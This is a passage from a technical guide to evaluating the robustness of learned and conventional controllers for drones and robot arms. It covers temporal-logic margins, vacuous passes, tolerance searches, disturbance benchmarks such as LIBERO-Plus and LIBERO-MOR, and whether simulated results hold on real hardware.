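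Another option is to average the margin over time, as Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) do in a controller that repeatedly plans ahead. If the requirement contains no "or", the controller's planning problem becomes a convex quadratic program, which computers can solve efficiently. As a test result, however, a plain average can be badly misleading. Flight B's five clearance terms average +0.9 m, although the drone violated the limit twice. A safer way to include duration is to keep the ordinary margin and add up the shortfall over time. The total is 0.3 m × 0.2 s = 0.06 metre-seconds for the brief dip and 6 metre-seconds for the long hover.

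Averaging over many runs raises a similar difficulty. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, do not train controllers for the highest average margin because a controller could raise its average by doing very well on a few runs and still violate the requirement often. For example, seven flights at +1.0 m and three at −0.3 m average 0.61 m despite three failures, while ten flights at +0.2 m have a lower average but never fail.

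Researchers also use smoothed margins, in which every reading has some influence. A common version replaces the minimum with

soft minimum = −(1/k) × ln(sum of exp(−k × m) over all readings m)

where a larger k brings the result closer to the true minimum. For flight A's clearance terms, k = 10 gives 0.19 m, close to the true 0.2 m, but k = 2 gives −0.14 m and turns a pass into a failure. The result also depends on how often the sensors record. If every reading appears twice, the soft minimum falls by ln(2)/k, or 0.07 m for k = 10. Smoothing mainly helps programs that improve a controller by following gradients, although Bozkurt and colleagues note that gradients can vanish or explode over long traces. For reporting a test, the ordinary minimum is the better choice.

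### When a requirement is met vacuously

Suppose the drone must slow to 1 m per second within two seconds whenever an obstacle is less than 5 m away. STL treats "if A then B" as "not A, or B", so a flight over an empty field passes even if the drone never slows down. If the nearest obstacle is always 40 m away, the margin is at least 40 − 5 = 35 m. In a table of results, this flight would look like the drone's best performance, although it didn't test the rule.

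Assumptions about the environment can have the same effect. If the requirement is to keep 1.5 m clear as long as the wind stays below 8 m per second, a drone that hits a wall in a wind of 8.1 m per second passes with a margin of 0.1. *A Science of CPS Robustness* notes that, in general, such a requirement no longer constrains the guarantee once the assumption is broken. It describes a logic called rLTL, which has five truth values instead of two and is meant to ensure that a small violation of the assumption leads to only a small violation of the guarantee. However, five truth values give much less detail than a margin in metres.

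Missing data can also produce a vacuous pass. Suppose the drone must hover over the pad from second 50 to second 60, but it crashes and the recording ends at second 45. The window contains no readings, and the minimum of an empty set is by convention plus infinity, so the crashed drone gets the best possible margin. The algorithm in Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026), *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, follows this convention. An "eventually" requirement is less dangerous because an empty window gives minus infinity and the run fails.

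A vacuity check catches these cases. The evaluator confirms that every window contains readings and counts the runs in which the condition actually arose. The evaluator can also replace "slow down" with something impossible and recompute the verdict. If the flight still passes, slowing down had nothing to do with the result. Counting only the relevant runs shrinks the sample. If an obstacle came within 5 m in only 12 of 100 flights, the evidence about slowing down comes from those 12, and the evaluator may have to design more flights with obstacles. It also helps to pair each safety condition with a task, because a drone that never takes off passes a requirement that covers only clearance.

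### From the margin of a trace to the tolerance of a system

Flight A's margin of 0.2 m means that the flight would still meet the requirement if its recorded path shifted by less than 0.2 m. The drone may not withstand a gust that pushes it that far, because a real gust also changes what the policy does next. If an engineer could prove that gusts up to a certain strength never move the path by more than 0.15 m, flight A's margin would cover them all, but such proofs are rarely available for learned policies.

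Zhang and colleagues therefore define a separate property of the whole system. They called it "robustness" in 2023 and, for learned controllers, "tolerance" in 2024. The new name avoids confusion, because many papers call the margin of a single trace "robustness". Let d be a list of the system's parameters, such as payload and motor strength, and let d₀ be their nominal values. The controller tolerates d if every possible run under d has a margin of at least zero. Its tolerance is the set of all d that it tolerates.

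Since nobody can compute this set for a realistic system, they search for the smallest deviation that breaks the requirement:

minimise the distance between d and d₀, subject to worst(d) < 0

Here worst(d) is the smallest margin of any run under d. The aim is to find small deviations, because these are more likely to occur in practice and because any controller will fail if the deviation is large enough.

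The search has two layers. The upper layer picks a deviation to test, such as a drone with 0.3 kg of extra payload and motors 5% weaker than normal. The lower layer simulates that drone from many starting positions to find the run with the lowest margin. It continues after finding a violation because the upper layer uses the lowest margin, along with the size of the deviation, to choose which deviations to try next. Zhang and colleagues ran the upper layer with random choices and with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly moves its candidates towards the best ones so far.

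A simpler, one-layer search minimises the sum of the distance and the margin. Suppose one deviation has a distance of 0.10 and a margin of −0.01, and another has a distance of 0.35 and a margin of −0.30. The sums are 0.09 and 0.05, so the search ranks the larger deviation ahead, although the smaller one also breaks the requirement. In their 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues allowed the one-layer and two-layer searches 10,000 simulations per run. On a task where a car drives in a circle, the smallest violation had a distance of 0.143 with the one-layer search and 0.102 with the two-layer search. On a simulated lunar lander, the one-layer search found no violations, while the two-layer search found one at a distance of 0.026.

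They then helped the upper layer by comparing each deviation's worst run with the worst run under nominal conditions. If the two runs look different, the controller is probably closer to failing, even if the margin has hardly changed. Adding this comparison reduced the smallest distance on four of six systems, including the circling car, where it fell to 0.068. The distance increased on the other two, adaptive cruise control and a water tank.

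### Conventional and learned controllers compared

The 2023 experiments included five systems with both a conventional controller and one trained by reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues varied two parameters of each system. For the cart and pole, these were the cart's mass and the force of the push. The table gives totals over three random searches of 100 deviations each, along with the smallest deviation that either search method found to break the controller. Distances are normalised, and the largest that broke a controller was about 0.7.

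| System | Conventional: deviations that broke it | Learned: deviations that broke it | Conventional: smallest distance | Learned: smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 27 of 300 | 66 of 300 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Lunar lander | 73 of 300 | 99 of 300 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 1 of 300 | 55 of 300 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Water tank | 108 of 300 | 90 of 300 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
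| Engine fuel control | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | none found | none found |

The random counts are the fairer comparison, because they estimate how much of the parameter range breaks each controller. CMA-ES concentrates its guesses near the boundary between passing and failing, so its counts poorly represent the range as a whole.

The conventional controller did better on three systems, by a very wide margin on cruise control. It also failed less often than the learned controller when Zhang and colleagues varied three or four parameters of these systems, with 40 failures against 74 for the cart and pole, 134 against 210 for the lander, and 1 against 59 for cruise control. The learned controller did better on the water tank. The difference in failure counts there is small enough to be chance, but the learned controller withstood much larger deviations before its first failure. The lander shows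 why both measures are useful, since its two controllers fail at equally small deviations but the learned one fails more often.

These results don't show that learned controllers are less tolerant in general. Each system had only one controller of each kind, and Zhang and colleagues took several of them from other projects, so differences in tuning could explain much of the gap. They present the comparison as an observation, not the aim of the study. They conclude that the fuel controllers are always robust within the tested range, but a search that finds no violation can't prove that none exists.

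Their maps of the worst margin also suggest that, as the deviation grew, the margin often declined gradually for conventional controllers but was more likely to drop suddenly for learned ones. If this holds more widely, an evaluator who has tested a learned drone policy with payloads of 1.0 kg and 1.4 kg should be wary of assuming that 1.2 kg is safe.

The distance measure has its own weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues note that a heavier cart with a stronger push may behave much like the original, even though the measure counts this as a large deviation. The measure also doesn't account for how often a deviation occurs. A drone may carry a slightly heavy parcel every day and have a slightly weak motor once a year, but the search can treat both as equally far from normal.

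## Choosing the disturbances to test against

A margin describes one flight under the conditions that happened to occur. To test robustness, the evaluator has to choose the conditions, and that choice can change the measured success rate by tens of percentage points.

Much of the recent evidence comes from robot arms, because several research groups have added disturbances to the same benchmark, LIBERO. Its four standard suites contain 40 simulated tasks for a single arm, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. Most of the policies in these studies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Several complete more than 95% of the tasks without disturbances, so their undisturbed scores are now too close together to compare them well.

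### Where a disturbance can enter the loop

The table goes once round the drone's loop. The strengths are illustrative.

| Where it enters | Example | How to set its strength | Sign of an unrealistic setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Low sun whites out part of the camera image | Share of the image lost: 5%, 15%, 30% | A person looking at the same images couldn't find the obstacle either |
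| Instruction | The delivery address contains typing errors | Share of characters changed: 3%, 10%, 25% | A human courier couldn't tell which pad it means |
| Sense of its own pose | Satellite positioning drifts beside a tall building | Error: 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 m | The error jumps at random ten times a second, while a real one drifts |
| Action | Commands reach the motors late | Delay: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 s | The autopilot's own safety timeout would already have stopped the drone |
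| Dynamics | The parcel is heavier than usual | Extra mass: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 kg | The motors couldn't lift the load under any policy |
| Surroundings | Parked vans stand near the pad | Number of vans and the gaps between them | No route to the pad stays 1.5 m clear |

Most of the signs in the last column concern whether a skilled pilot could still complete the task. If nobody could, we learn nothing about the policy from a failure. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a disturbance close to this limit. Its harshest setting deletes each attribute and spatial relation from the instruction with probability 0.92, while the success check still requires the original object. "Pick up the black bowl between the plate and the ramekin" can become "pick up the black bowl". If the table has two black bowls, a policy that picks up the other one fails even though it followed the instruction.

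A disturbance's pattern over time matters as much as its size. If a position error is independent at each reading, averaging ten readings shrinks it to about a third (1/√10), but averaging barely helps if the error drifts slowly. A test with independent errors may therefore make a policy that smooths its readings look more robust than it is. Logs from real flights are the best guide to both size and pattern.

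### Matched clean runs

To blame a failure on a disturbance, the evaluator needs to know what would have happened without it. The evaluator can find out with a matched clean run, which has the same task, starting state and random seed (the number that fixes a simulator's random draws) but no disturbance. The seed should also fix any random noise that the policy draws and the disturbance, so that every policy faces, for example, the same smear on the same part of the lens.

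Chen and colleagues ran 40 tasks with five seeds each, which gives 200 clean runs per policy. They then repeated all 200 under 22 disturbances at three strengths, for 13,200 disturbed runs. With seven policies, the total is 93,800 rollouts. They summarise the result as

relative robustness = disturbed success rate / clean success rate

π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, has a clean success rate of 97.00% and a disturbed success rate of 62.68%. Its relative robustness, which is the disturbed rate divided by the clean rate, is therefore 65%. Across the seven policies, clean success ranges from 79% to 97%, disturbed success from 40% to 63%, and relative robustness from 50% to 65%.

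A report of relative robustness should include both success rates as well as their ratio. A policy that falls from 50% to 45% has a relative robustness of 90%, while one that falls from 98% to 80% has only 82%, yet most operators would want the second. The ratio also omits how many matched pairs of runs had different outcomes. Suppose that in 10 of 200 pairs the clean run succeeds and the disturbed run fails, while in 8 the opposite happens. The success rate drops by only one percentage point, but the disturbance changed the outcome in 18 pairs.

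A clean baseline can also be misleading. In LIBERO-MOR, saving the camera images as JPEGs at quality 90, a change most people would hardly notice, cuts π0.5's success rate from 97% to 74.5%. All 22 disturbances lower π0.5's success rate by at least 21 points at their mildest setting, and the same is true of three other policies, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and GR00T-N1.7. Oddly, π0.5 succeeds in 75.5% of runs with one distracting object on the table and in 93% with five. Chen and colleagues don't explain why even the mildest disturbances cause such large drops. Something besides the disturbance may differ between the clean and disturbed runs. If π0.5 scored 76% in the disturbed set-up with no disturbance applied, its relative robustness would be 82% instead of 65%.

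Evaluators can check whether the disturbance code itself affects performance by running it at strength zero, which should reproduce the result without disturbances. Without that check, LIBERO-MOR's comparisons between disturbances are more trustworthy than its absolute performance losses.

### Graded severity

Testing a disturbance at several strengths shows whether a policy declines gradually or collapses. At the mildest strength of motion blur, 5 pixels wide, two policies look similar on LIBERO-MOR, with OpenVLA-OFT succeeding in 56% of runs and TBD-VLA in 65.5%. At 15 pixels, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in only 2%, while TBD-VLA still succeeds in 64.5%.

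Labels such as "mild" and "strong" mean little outside the benchmark that uses them. LIBERO-MOR's strongest random noise on actions has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a normalised scale. That is the weakest level in *RobustVLA* (2025), another test based on LIBERO, whose strongest level is 0.3. Increasing the strength of a disturbance may also change its kind. When LIBERO-MOR withholds the arm's pose readings, the mildest setting repeats the previous reading, but the two stronger settings substitute zeros, which a policy may treat as a real pose.

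*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead grades the difficulty of test cases by how many of four reference models solve them, from all four at level 1 to none at level 5. This is useful for finding hard cases, but the four models' combined success falls from level to level by definition. An engineer who wants to know how much camera movement a robot tolerates needs a scale in degrees or centimetres.

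### Cameras and starting poses

Fei and colleagues varied seven aspects of the LIBERO tasks and tested ten models. They generated 14,000 variants, removed those that all or nearly all models solved, and kept 10,030. A year later, in *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark on ABot-M0, a newer model they had trained only on the standard tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the models.

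| What changes | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4 | 13.8 | 1.8 | 65.7 |
| Arm's starting pose | 31.9 | 6.0 | 46.2 | 60.8 |
| Instruction | 79.5 | 58.8 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Lighting | 88.7 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 94.9 |
| Background | 93.3 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 94.1 |
| Image noise and blur | 75.8 | 79.0 | 21.2 | 90.2 |
| Object layout | 74.2 | 68.9 | 31.9 | 79.1 |
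| All 10,030 variants | 69.6 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 80.0 |

Four models with nearly the same undisturbed score differ by up to 37 points overall when disturbed. For three of them, the largest drops come from changing the camera viewpoint and the starting pose. UniVLA's score drops more with image noise and a changed layout than with a new starting pose.

Fei and colleagues report that performance fell from 95% to below 30% under "modest" changes, but some of their changes are large. They move the camera to as much as twice its normal distance, or between 15 and 75 degrees around the scene. A fixed camera in a factory might never move that far, although someone could easily tilt it by accident by 2 to 10 degrees, the range used in their tests.

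The viewpoint tests move only the external camera, so a second camera on the robot's wrist helps a great deal. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 56.4% of these tests with the wrist view, and a version without it succeeds in 10.4%.

The wrist view can become a weakness when its images arrive late. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tests six models in about 196,000 simulated runs with degraded, missing, outdated and contradictory camera views, as well as changes to the scene. When one of the two cameras delivers delayed, frozen or replayed images, average success falls from above 92% to between 17% and 35%, depending on the model. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds less often with outdated wrist images (10.9%) than with outdated external ones (37.2%). LaWAM, a model that also predicts how the scene will develop, does worse with outdated external images (10.0%) than with outdated wrist images (23.3%).

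The same team also made 200 runs on a real arm. Delaying the external camera by one replanning cycle cut π0.5's successes on a pick-and-place task from ten in ten to two in ten, but made no difference on a simpler box-moving task. Ten runs per condition is very few, though a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The results suggest that evaluators can't assume a policy that tolerates a delay on one task will tolerate it on another.

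Models also differ in how well they tolerate errors in the arm's pose readings. In LIBERO-MOR, replacing every pose reading with zeros leaves TBD-VLA with 0.5% success and OpenVLA-OFT with 6.5%, while π0.5 stays at 70.5%, about the same as at the mildest setting. This suggests that π0.5 can tolerate a dead sensor, but random errors in the reported hand position still cut its success to 31% at the strongest setting.

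### Instructions

A policy can score well under a disturbance because it never used the disturbed input. In LIBERO-Plus, rewording the instruction lowered the models' success less than most other changes did, so Fei and colleagues tried removing the instruction. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one suite of tasks and clearly worse only on the suite of long tasks. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero because the models tended to fetch the original object. They conclude that the models largely ignore language.

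In LIBERO-MOR, adding a single irrelevant clause to an otherwise intact instruction reduces OpenVLA-OFT to 0.5% success and a related model, AVA-VLA, to 1.5%, although the other five policies perform far better. This complicates the previous conclusion, because a model that ignored its instructions entirely would not react this way. OpenVLA-OFT may need only a rough match to a familiar instruction, and an unfamiliar clause may prevent that match. The two benchmarks also differ in wording and possibly in model version, so testing one kind of rewording is not enough.

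*LIBERO-VPro* deals with the same ambiguity by labelling some of its tests diagnostic, meaning that a high score may be a bad sign. All six models still succeed 81% to 93% of the time when the target object is covered in the camera images, probably because they reach for the place where it usually stands. If the evaluator moves the target and puts another object in its old place, π0.5's success rate falls from 97% to 22% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 97% to 4%.

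### Actions and dynamics

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025; not the team behind iPad) tested 17 disturbances in a different paper called *RobustVLA* and concluded that actions are the most fragile site. Action noise of 2.5% of the allowed range cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and 5% made it fail completely. In LIBERO-MOR, however, actions are the second most robust of five sites, and π0.5 still succeeds in 68.5% of runs with the strongest action noise.

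The models and the mix of disturbances both differ. Guo and colleagues include a constant bias, which adds up over time. If each of 100 actions is off by 0.05 in the same direction, the total error is 5. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 partly cancel, so the typical total is 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. For the drone, a bent propeller could therefore be more dangerous than a jittery motor that causes errors of the same average size.

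Delayed actions hurt all seven policies in LIBERO-MOR. With a delay of five control steps, their relative robustness ranges from 16% to 45%. Randomly dropping up to a fifth of the actions harms every policy less than this delay does. Changes in dynamics do about as much harm as dropped actions. When objects have between half and twice their normal weight and friction, π0.5 succeeds in 71% of runs, compared with 72.5% when a fifth of its actions are dropped.

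### Surroundings and collisions

An extra object at the edge of the table tests whether a policy gets distracted, while one in the robot's path also tests whether it can avoid a collision. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) placed 6 to 15 obstacles in the space that the arms sweep through during a normal demonstration. They tested three models on 80 tasks for a two-armed robot in four simulated rooms. They counted a run as a collision if the robot moved a non-target object by more than 1 cm, turned it by more than 0.1 radians, or kept pressing on the furniture with more than 10 newtons.

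Clutter reduces π0.5's success rate only from 70% to 61%, but it reduces the rate of success *without a collision* from 66% to 48% and raises the share of runs with a collision from 12% to 32%. A requirement that covered only task success would miss most of this damage. Most of the loss comes with the first six obstacles, and adding more makes little difference.

Training explains part of the result, since the models had been trained in cluttered scenes. On 12 of the tasks, Li and colleagues compared two copies of π0.5, each trained on 8,000 demonstrations. The copy trained only on tidy scenes succeeded in 24% of the cluttered runs, while the copy trained on an even mix of tidy and cluttered scenes succeeded in 50%. Evaluators should therefore record which disturbances were included in a policy's training.

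In the same benchmark, rewording the instructions lowered scores by 6 to 8 points, while the visual changes did not lower them. The camera matters most in LIBERO-Plus, but the two results may not conflict, because the RoboPRO tests never move the camera to a new viewpoint and their blur is mild. Its width is 0.5, the mildest of LIBERO-MOR's three defocus settings. At the strongest setting, 4.0, π0.5 fails every run. Rankings of disturbance sites depend on the strengths each team chose, and nobody has established a common scale for comparing, for example, a centimetre of camera movement with a misspelt word.

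### Natural or adversarial, single or combined

A natural disturbance imitates something that happens by itself, such as a gust of wind. An adversarial one is the most damaging disturbance that a search can find within a size limit. When Guo and colleagues train their own model, they search for the small change to the actions that most increases the model's training error, because measuring the change's effect on success at every step would be too hard. In a pilot study, training error and success rate had a correlation of −0.95, so training error seems a reasonable substitute for success rate, at least for their model.

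Natural disturbances suit an operator who wants to know how often deliveries will fail. Adversarial disturbances are a better choice when somebody might attack the system or when a single failure is unacceptable. But an adversarial failure may require a pattern of errors that no wind or worn motor would produce, and finding such a failure doesn't show how likely the system is to fail.

Most benchmarks apply one disturbance at a time because this makes failures easier to explain. Real disturbances often occur together, and one can worsen the effect of another. For example, a heavy parcel leaves the drone's motors with less power to resist a gust. Suppose the drone's relative robustness is 0.9 in wind and 0.8 with a heavy parcel. If neither disturbance changed the proportional effect of the other, relative robustness with both would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A measured value of 0.55 would mean that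 the combination does more harm than the separate effects predict.

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of disturbances drawn from a set of six, with 2,000 runs for each condition. They report a consistently negative covariance among successful runs, which means that relative robustness to two disturbances together was lower than the product of the relative robustness to each alone. Multiplying the results of single tests would therefore have overestimated robustness to the pair.

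Testing every pair of disturbances takes many runs. For example, LIBERO-MOR's 22 disturbances at three strengths give 66 single settings but 2,079 pairs of settings. It makes sense to start with pairs that have a common cause, such as rain on the lens and wind, or that draw on the same reserve, such as wind and payload.

### A bounded set or a probability distribution

The evaluator can require a drone to cope with every wind in a bounded set, such as all winds up to 12 m per second, and judge it by its worst result. The evaluator can instead draw winds from a probability distribution based on weather records and measure the average success rate, but rare conditions contribute little to that average.

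Suppose the drone succeeds in 99% of flights in winds below 4 m per second, 90% between 4 and 8, and 60% between 8 and 12. At an inland site where these winds occur 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, its overall success rate is 94.8%. At a coastal site where they occur 30%, 40% and 30% of the time, it is 83.7%. The drone's success rate in its worst wind band is 60% at both sites.

Testing against a set of disturbances does not require knowing how often each one occurs, but the evaluator must judge where the set ends, and a slightly wider set may turn a pass into a failure. Testing against a distribution gives an average success rate that an operator can use for planning, but only at sites with similar weather. If the evaluator records success separately for each band of disturbances, anyone can recompute the average for a new site without more flights. The statistics of repeated runs determine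 how many flights each band needs.

### What an average over disturbances depends on

Benchmarks that report one overall score also use a distribution over disturbances, though often an accidental one. LIBERO-MOR gives its 22 disturbances equal weight. Ten affect vision, four language, three the arm's sense of its pose, three its actions and two the environment. Vision makes up 45% of the score and the environment 9% only because the benchmark includes more visual disturbances.

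Giving the five sites equal weight changes the order of the three weakest policies:

| Policy | Relative robustness, 22 disturbances weighted equally | Relative robustness, five sites weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| AVA-VLA | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| UniVLA | 50.2% | 56.0% |

Weighting the sites equally moves UniVLA from last place to first of the three on the same runs, because its main weakness is vision. Equal weights are no more correct, since they make each environment disturbance count five times as much as each vision disturbance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes a particular mixture of tests and that a robot with frequent communication delays would need a different mixture.

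The overall score in LIBERO-Plus weights every variant equally, so it depends on how many variants in each category remained after filtering. ABot-M0's 80.0% would be 81.2% if the seven categories counted equally. The difference is small because the categories are similar in size.

For the drone, the weights in the average success rate should come from the operator's records of how often each disturbance occurs. If 30% of flights meet strong wind and 1% meet a garbled address, an average that weights the two equally does not estimate the success rate on the operator's flights. Where no records exist, the evaluator should publish the success rate for each disturbance at each strength and leave out the overall average.

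## Choosing a simulator, a hardware rig or the field

Testing a few dozen disturbances at three strengths each soon requires thousands of runs. No operator would fly a real drone past walls in strong wind that many times, so evaluators execute most proposed actions in simulation and use the real machine only for a small number of checks.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes three levels of simulation. Model-in-the-loop testing uses mathematical models of the machine and its control algorithm. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the real control software against a simulated machine. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical parts, such as the drone's flight computer. The path simulator in the table is close to the first level. The running times for it and the full simulator are rough, and the costs of the rig and the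 field trial are illustrative.

| Test bed | Feedback it returns | What it leaves out | Cost per run | Failures that the other test beds tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path simulator | Estimated position, simulated depth image | Momentum, motors, flight controller, wind | 30 seconds | Obstacle layouts too rare to turn up in a few hundred slower runs |
| Full physics simulator | Position, speed, tilt, camera images, autopilot logs | Real air and lenses, the drone's own computer | 5 minutes | Overshoot in turns, in layouts too dangerous to fly |
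| Hardware rig | The same, plus processor load and delays | Real air, vibration, the airframe | The length of the flight, plus set-up | Late commands from an overloaded flight computer, before anyone risks a flight |
| Supervised field trial | Onboard logs, external position tracking | Conditions the crew can't create or won't risk | 15 minutes for two people | Effects that nobody put in a model |

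### From a path simulator to a real drone

*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) describes PRGenUAV-LFS, a test generator built around a simplified simulator. The simulator runs the same path planner as the full PX4 set-up and gives it a depth image of the obstacles from the drone's position, but it models movement crudely. Every simulated tenth of a second, the drone moves in a straight line towards the planner's next point, at up to 3 m per second and more slowly if it has to turn sharply. The drone has no momentum, so it can't swing wide out of a turn. However, the simulator is about ten times faster than the full one.

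Aerialist, the test bench that Shrinah and Eder used for their full simulations, runs the real PX4 autopilot software, usually with the physics simulator Gazebo. A single test takes several minutes. According to Khatiri and colleagues, PX4's logs contain the drone's actual positions and its waypoints before and after obstacle avoidance. An evaluator can therefore tell whether a near miss came from a bad waypoint or from poor tracking of a good one. Aerialist originally supported only PX4, but *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes a version for the walking robot ANYmal.

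A hardware rig mainly tests timing. Suppose the delivery drone's policy needs 60 milliseconds per decision on a workstation but 130 on the drone's own computer. The policy then misses its 100-millisecond cycle on the drone, but this wouldn't show up in a simulator that pauses while the policy computes. Because the flight computer runs in real time, a 60-second flight takes at least 60 seconds on the rig.

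Real motors may behave differently from simulated ones. Simulators often assume that motors respond immediately, but *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) gives a motor time constant of about 0.15 seconds for very small drones. Such a motor has made only about half of a requested change when the next command arrives 0.1 seconds later.

Field trials need people as well as time. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) repeated simulated failures on a real six-rotor drone. One person watched the software's state on a screen while a pilot watched the drone, and the pilot had to take over once to prevent a crash. The team left out one failure because it couldn't control satellite reception and another because the test might have caused a crash.

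*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) treats its real flights, made in a netted cage, as demonstrations and never pools them with simulated ones. This is sensible because pooling can hide failures in the real flights. If 10 of 990 simulated flights and 5 of 10 real flights fail, the pooled success rate is still 98.5%.

### How far 24 hours of computing goes

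At 5 minutes per test, one computer can run 288 full simulations in 24 hours (1,440 minutes). If every candidate first takes 30 seconds in the path simulator, and a share p then goes on to the full simulator, the budget covers

number of candidates = 1,440 / (0.5 + 5p)

| Share sent on | Candidates screened | Full simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,440 | 144 |
| 50% | 480 | 240 |
| 90% | 288 | 259 |

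Screening therefore saves nothing if it sends on 90% or more of the candidates. Running tests in parallel also allows more tests within the same budget. Chambers and colleagues completed 11,160 simulated flights in 248 hours on one eight-core computer, an average of one every 80 seconds.

Shrinah and colleagues generated 2,716 obstacle layouts at random within set limits, and 265 of them, about 10%, brought the drone within 1.5 m of an obstacle. At that rate, 288 unscreened simulations would include about 29 dangerous layouts, and the 1,440 screened candidates would include about 144. If the path simulator flags 144 candidates and 100 of these are dangerous, the evaluator finds 100 dangerous layouts instead of 29, but the path simulator has wrongly discarded about 44 other dangerous ones.

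This is a good trade for someone who wants failures to fix. But the 44 are unlikely to be a random selection. A simulator without momentum tends to discard the layouts in which the drone swings wide out of a turn, and another week of screening would discard more of the same kind. The evaluator might then conclude that the drone turns safely. The evaluator also can't estimate the drone's success rate from the selected runs, since it passes only 44 of the 144 full simulations (31%) but would pass 90% of all candidates.

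One remedy is to raise the threshold for full simulation from a predicted clearance of 1.5 m to, say, 2.5 m, though this means running more full simulations. Another is to run a random sample of the discarded layouts. Running 50 of the 1,296 would take just over four hours and have about an 80% chance of including at least one of the 44. If several turn out to be dangerous, the path simulator needs a better model of movement or a higher threshold.

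Shrinah and colleagues later replaced the path simulator with a small neural network that predicts the drone's clearance directly from the positions and sizes of the obstacles. Of the 900 full simulations they allotted to layouts the network selected, 375 (42%) were dangerous. The network's typical prediction error was between 0.71 and 1.46 m on the three missions, which is large relative to a limit of 1.5 m. They measured this error on layouts the network had selected, so it reflects false alarms better than dangerous layouts the network wrongly discarded. Training and validating the network also required the 2,716 earlier simulations. At 5 minutes each, these would take one computer more than nine days, so a learned screen saves time only if the team uses it many times.

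### Do simulated results hold on the machine?

The most direct way to check a simulator is with paired runs, which use the same policy, task, starting position and disturbance in simulation and in reality. *FlightDiffusion* (2025) reports nine drone manoeuvres, each flown twenty times in Gazebo and twenty times for real. Success rates in the two settings did not differ significantly (p = 0.758), and the paper calls them "statistically equivalent". That claim is too strong, because a test with only nine pairs could miss a sizeable difference, and this one compares only averages. If the simulator overestimated the success rate for landing by 20 points and underestimated it for tunnel flight by 20, the errors would cancel out in the average. Evaluators should publish the difference for each manoeuvre.

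A simulator can also be wrong about success rates but right about which policy is better. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a video-generating model replaces the physical scene and produces the camera images that follow each action. It ranked eight versions of a robot policy accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved. That is good enough for choosing a version, but not for showing that it meets a 95% success requirement. To show that, the evaluator needs the mean bias, which *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) defines as the average of simulated minus real success rates.

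#### Ranking policies

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five robot-arm policies in three simulators and on a real arm, using 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The table gives the rank correlation between simulated and real success rates for each kind of disturbance.

| Disturbance | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
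| Vision | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Object layout | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Instruction | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.5 | not tested | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

REALM has the best average, but VLA-Arena reproduced the real ranking of the policies exactly for changed instructions and not at all for changed vision. An evaluator should therefore check a simulator separately for each kind of disturbance. These numbers are uncertain, because five policies in random order would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Each policy also had only five real runs per task and disturbance, so the real ranking may be partly wrong.

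Rank correlation penalises all swaps between neighbouring policies equally. Suppose three drone policies succeed in 90%, 85% and 60% of real flights. Swapping either the first two or the last two in simulation gives a rank correlation of 0.5, although swapping the last two is a much worse mistake. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) distinguishes them. For each policy, the evaluator finds the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over all policies. The first swap gives (0.05 + 0.05 + 0) / 3 = 0.03 and the second gives (0 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.17. REALM's average MMRV is 0.03, compared with 0.06 for VLA-Arena and 0.13 for SIMPLER.

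Some studies report much closer agreement. *RoboWorld* (2026) also uses a neural network to generate what the robot sees, and its ranking of eight policies has a correlation of 0.97 with a leaderboard of real trials. The agreement improved as the number of trials grew. The high correlation doesn't show that RoboWorld is a better simulator than REALM, because policies that differ widely in skill are easier to rank, and the figure isn't broken down by disturbance.

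Pooling results can also inflate a correlation. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 method-task pairs because rankings of only four methods per task are unstable. But if some tasks are easy and others hard in both settings, the pooled correlation can be high even when the simulator ranks the methods wrongly within every task. *H2RBench* therefore also reports MMRV for individual tasks.

#### Agreement on what causes failure

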